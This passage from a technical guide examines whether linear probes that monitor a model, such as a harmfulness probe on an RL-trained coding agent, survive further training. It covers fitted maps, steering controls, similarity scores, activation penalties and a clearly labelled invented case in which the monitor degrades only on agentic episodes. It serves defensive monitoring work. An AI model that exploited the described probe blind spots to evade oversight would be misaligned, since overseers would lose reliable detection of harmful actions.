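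### Fit a map on chat and test it on episodes

If training relocated the concept in the same way everywhere, one linear map should undo the change. With $h$ for the reference model's activations and $h'$ for the trained model's, the developer looks for a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$h \approx A h' + b$$

for the same text at the same position. The original probe can then read $Ah' + b$. Fitting the map requires no labels, which helps if labelled episodes are scarce.

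There is some evidence that this works. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probe performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and that a map of this kind, fitted on paired activations, restored it in all nine cases tested.

A map fitted on chat can fail on episodes, so the developer should fit one map on chat and another on some of the episodes, then test both on the remaining episodes. If the chat map works there, training made much the same change in both kinds of context. If only the episode map works, the change depends on context. For example, a switch that reverses a concept direction only when tools are present would make the chat map fail, because the best chat map would be the identity, which does not undo the reversal.

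In a space of 4,096 dimensions, $A$ has about 17 million entries. Fitting it requires many more positions than dimensions, a penalty on large entries, and held-out texts for testing.

The usual score for such a map is $R^2$, the share of the variance in $h$ that it predicts. This score can differ greatly between the two directions. In the two-unit network, a linear map predicts the collapsed layer $(x_1 + x_2, 0)$ perfectly from the original $(x_1, x_2)$, but a map the other way predicts only half the variance. Almudévar and Ortega prove more generally that a good map in one direction doesn't establish that two representations carry the same information about a task.

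A high $R^2$ over the whole vector can also hide the loss of one concept. If a concept accounts for 1% of the variance, a map can reach 0.99 without recovering any of it. The developer should therefore compute $R^2$ separately for the original probe's score.

### Steer along the old and new directions

A probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, the developer adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations and measures the change in a relevant behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing a request. The difference between the classes' average activations is a better direction to add than the probe's weights, which may include components that only cancel noise.

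The developer needs to measure the effect of the old direction on both the reference model and the trained model, and the effect of the new direction on the trained model. If the old direction has no effect on the trained model, that result is hard to interpret without the reference measurement, because the direction may never have influenced the behaviour.

Almost any large enough shift in activations will change a model's output, so steering also needs controls. Laubrock moved activations up and down the concept direction by two standard deviations and took half the difference between the two effects. He compared the result with the effects of 50 random directions, chosen from those along which activations vary most, and of 50 differences between random halves of the texts in each class. A real concept direction should have a larger effect than nearly all of these. He also recorded how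 many of the shifted activations stayed within the range seen in ordinary texts.

Laubrock's main results show why decoding information from a model isn't enough to establish that the model uses it. He asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes recovered the correct answer almost perfectly from every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected that. It had the opposite effect when the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Their answers separated the two classes less well than before, by 0.34 standard deviations on average, although probes could still separate them well.

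In a further experiment he fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 conversations, both with and without about 2,000 labelled authorship judgments of news texts. The added examples improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook passages but made its answers on chat messages systematically wrong. Probe results at the positions of the texts changed little.

Steering at one layer and position can miss a concept that the model uses at another. Laubrock tested two models with activation patching, replacing activations at chosen positions with those from another checkpoint. From the middle layers onward, patching the positions after the text transferred the change in authorship judgments, but patching the text's own positions did not. If steering fails, the developer should try other layers and positions before concluding that the model no longer uses the concept.

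### What similarity scores ignore

Researchers often summarise drift with a single similarity score, which is quicker than running all these tests. But each score ignores certain changes, including some that break probes.

The cosine between two vectors measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths, but a few very large coordinates can dominate it. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 and all the others are 1, reversing the sign of all the others still leaves a cosine of 0.992. Tsatsos had this problem when comparing concept directions on raw activations. In one model family, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts. He got stable values after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model.

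The mean canonical correlation ignores shifts and all invertible linear changes, so it can't detect that a representation has moved. It is also uninformative when there are more dimensions than texts. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that any two full-rank representations then count as equivalent. A common remedy is to keep only the directions that explain 99% of the variance, but the concept may lie outside them.

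Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. If the rows of $R$ and $R'$ are the two models' activations for the same texts, it is

$$\min_{Q} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert$$

where $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Researchers usually centre the activations first, which also makes the distance ignore shifts.

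The table shows these measures for the two-unit network with normally distributed inputs and for a 4,096-dimensional layer that loses a concept accounting for 1% of its variance. The last two columns give the correlation between a probe's reading and the concept.

| Change | Mean cosine | Mean canonical correlation | Squared Procrustes distance, as a share of variance | Original probe | Refitted probe |
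|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Collapse | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Loss of a small concept | 0.995 | 0.9998 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance both fail to detect the rotation, even though it makes the original probe stop working. All three measures also stay close to the values for a perfect match when the small concept disappears, even though no probe can recover it.

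*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compares measures of representation similarity by how well they track changes in what a network can do. Canonical correlation and CKA often did badly, for instance at detecting the deletion of important directions, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. Procrustes distance is therefore a reasonable choice for detecting large losses of information, but a developer with a fixed probe should also compute the distance without first rotating one representation to match the other.

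### Reading the results together

| Result | Most likely reading | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe holds | The concept is still readable in the old way on these texts | Whether the threshold still works |
| Original probe fails, refitted probe holds | Training shifted or relocated the concept | Whether the refitted probe beats shuffled labels and a word classifier |
| Both probes fail | The layer no longer encodes the concept linearly, and may have lost it | Nonlinear probes and other layers |
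| Both probes hold, steering fails | The concept is readable, but the model no longer uses it at that point | Whether steering worked on the reference model, and whether it works at other positions |
| Everything holds on chat and fails on episodes | The change is confined to agentic contexts | Whether the tests worked on the reference model's episodes |

### An invented case

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with reinforcement learning and an output anchor on benign chat. The developer then tests the original harmfulness probe, which reads layer 19, on 400 chat answers and on 400 actions from 80 episodes. Each set is half harmful and half harmless. The numbers are invented.

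| Invented measurement | Chat | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per token | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| Original probe on the reference model (AUROC) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Original probe on the trained model | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Refitted probe on the reference model | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Refitted probe on the trained model | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Refitted probe on the trained model, shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.51 |
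| Original probe after a map fitted on chat | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Original probe after a map fitted on other episodes | not tested | 0.84 |
| Steering the reference model, old direction (change in log-odds of refusal) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Steering the trained model, old direction | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Steering the trained model, new direction | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The KL divergence is 0.004 on the anchor texts and about the same on other chat text. No control direction changes the log-odds of refusal by more than 0.3.

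On chat, every test gives nearly the same result before and after training. On episodes, the original probe's AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.61. The probe worked well on the reference model's activations for the same episodes, so the fall can't be explained by a lack of agentic text in the probe's training data. The refitted probe scores 0.85, close to the 0.87 it reaches on the reference model, so most of the information can still be recovered.

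The map fitted on other episodes restores nearly all of the accuracy lost on episodes, while the map fitted on chat doesn't help. Training therefore moved the concept's representation differently in the two contexts. The model still uses the concept, because steering along the new direction has almost the same effect as steering along the old direction did before training.

Training moved the concept's representation in agentic contexts but not in chat. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the original probe keeps only about 27% of the separation that the refitted probe finds. Rotating round clusters of activations by 74 degrees, with no other change, would have the same effect. The monitor may perform even worse in practice than its AUROC suggests. For example, if its threshold caught 78% of the harmful actions in the reference model and training also lowered all the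 scores, it might now catch only 30%.

With the same score from the original probe, we would have concluded that training erased the concept if the refitted probe had scored 0.62 on episodes and neither nonlinear probes nor probes at other layers had done better.

### Remedies for each result

If the original probe still works, the developer can keep using it after resetting its threshold on recent data. The result applies only to the checkpoint tested, so the developer needs to repeat the test after further training.

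When only the original probe fails, the simplest repair depends on how the representation moved. A new threshold can correct a uniform shift, like the one Libon and colleagues describe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, but a rotation requires a map or a refitted probe. The repair may not last, since the probe rotated by up to about 90 degrees when Libon and colleagues kept updating it during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* recommends explicitly recalibrating any probe that monitors a model still in training.

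Recalibrating a probe can't help when the activations no longer contain the information. In the same work, an objective that moved activations toward their own reconstruction made even freshly fitted probes less accurate. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or train again with a penalty on the activations. Meanwhile, the developer can run the trained model's texts through the frozen reference model, where the original probe still works.

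If both probes hold but steering fails, the probe still detects the concept in a text but may be a poor guide to what the model will do, so tests of behaviour become more important. Training the model to use the concept again is possible but risky. Laubrock's news examples, for instance, made answers about chat messages worse.

When the failures occur only in episodes, as in the invented case, the developer can refit the probe on episodes immediately and add episodes to the anchor data before the next run. The developer should then repeat the same tests on every repaired probe with new episodes, because testing on the episodes used for the repair would make the probe look better than it is.

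### Penalties on hidden activations

A more direct way to keep a representation in place is to penalise changes in the activations:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|\,|P|\,d} \sum_{\ell \in S} \sum_{i \in P} \big\lVert h_{\ell,i} - h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,i} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is a set of layers, $P$ a set of positions, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Unlike an output anchor, this penalises a rotation even if the outputs stay the same.

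In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), Dalal, Patel and colleagues applied such a penalty at all 24 decoder layers of a model that learns to control a robot from images and instructions. Without it, CKA between the trained and original models' text activations fell to 0.34 at the last layer, whereas with it CKA averaged 0.95 across layers. Average success on one set of altered simulated tasks rose from 61.0% to 68.1%.

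The penalty also limited what the model learned from the robot data. On scenes like those in training, new linear probes recovered the direction of the robot's next movement with 70.7% accuracy, against 86.0% without the penalty. On a different set of scenes, the anchored model did slightly better (28.5% against 21.4%). Dalal and colleagues then added a second loss that taught the model to name the direction of movement, which raised the anchored model's accuracy to 94.4% on the first set and 30.3% on the second. The full method took 28% more time per training step and 0.7 GB more memory than ordinary training.

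Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, applied the penalty to reward models, at the last layer and only on the answer tokens. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on preference labels from a smaller teacher model, then measured how much more accurate it was than its teacher. On the dataset used for training, the penalty raised this advantage from 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points. On a different dataset of helpful answers, it raised the advantage from 1.5 to 8.2 points.

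The weakest of the three penalty strengths tested worked best, and stronger penalties interfered with learning. Penalising middle layers instead of the last layer gave smaller gains on these two datasets (2.1 and 4.4 points) but a slightly larger gain on a third dataset. The penalty added about 14% to training time in a representative run.

Activation penalties, like output anchors, depend on the data used to compute them. Dalal and colleagues computed theirs only on robot data, and the model kept about 65% of its original accuracy on general questions about images, compared with 6% after ordinary training. In one of Le and colleagues' settings, a Qwen model trained on one dataset remained worse than its teacher on another at every penalty strength and choice of layer they tried.

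Neither study tested whether a probe fitted before training still worked afterwards. A developer who adds an activation penalty to keep such a probe working should include the probe's layer in the penalty, compute the penalty on episodes as well as chat, and run the same tests on the trained model.
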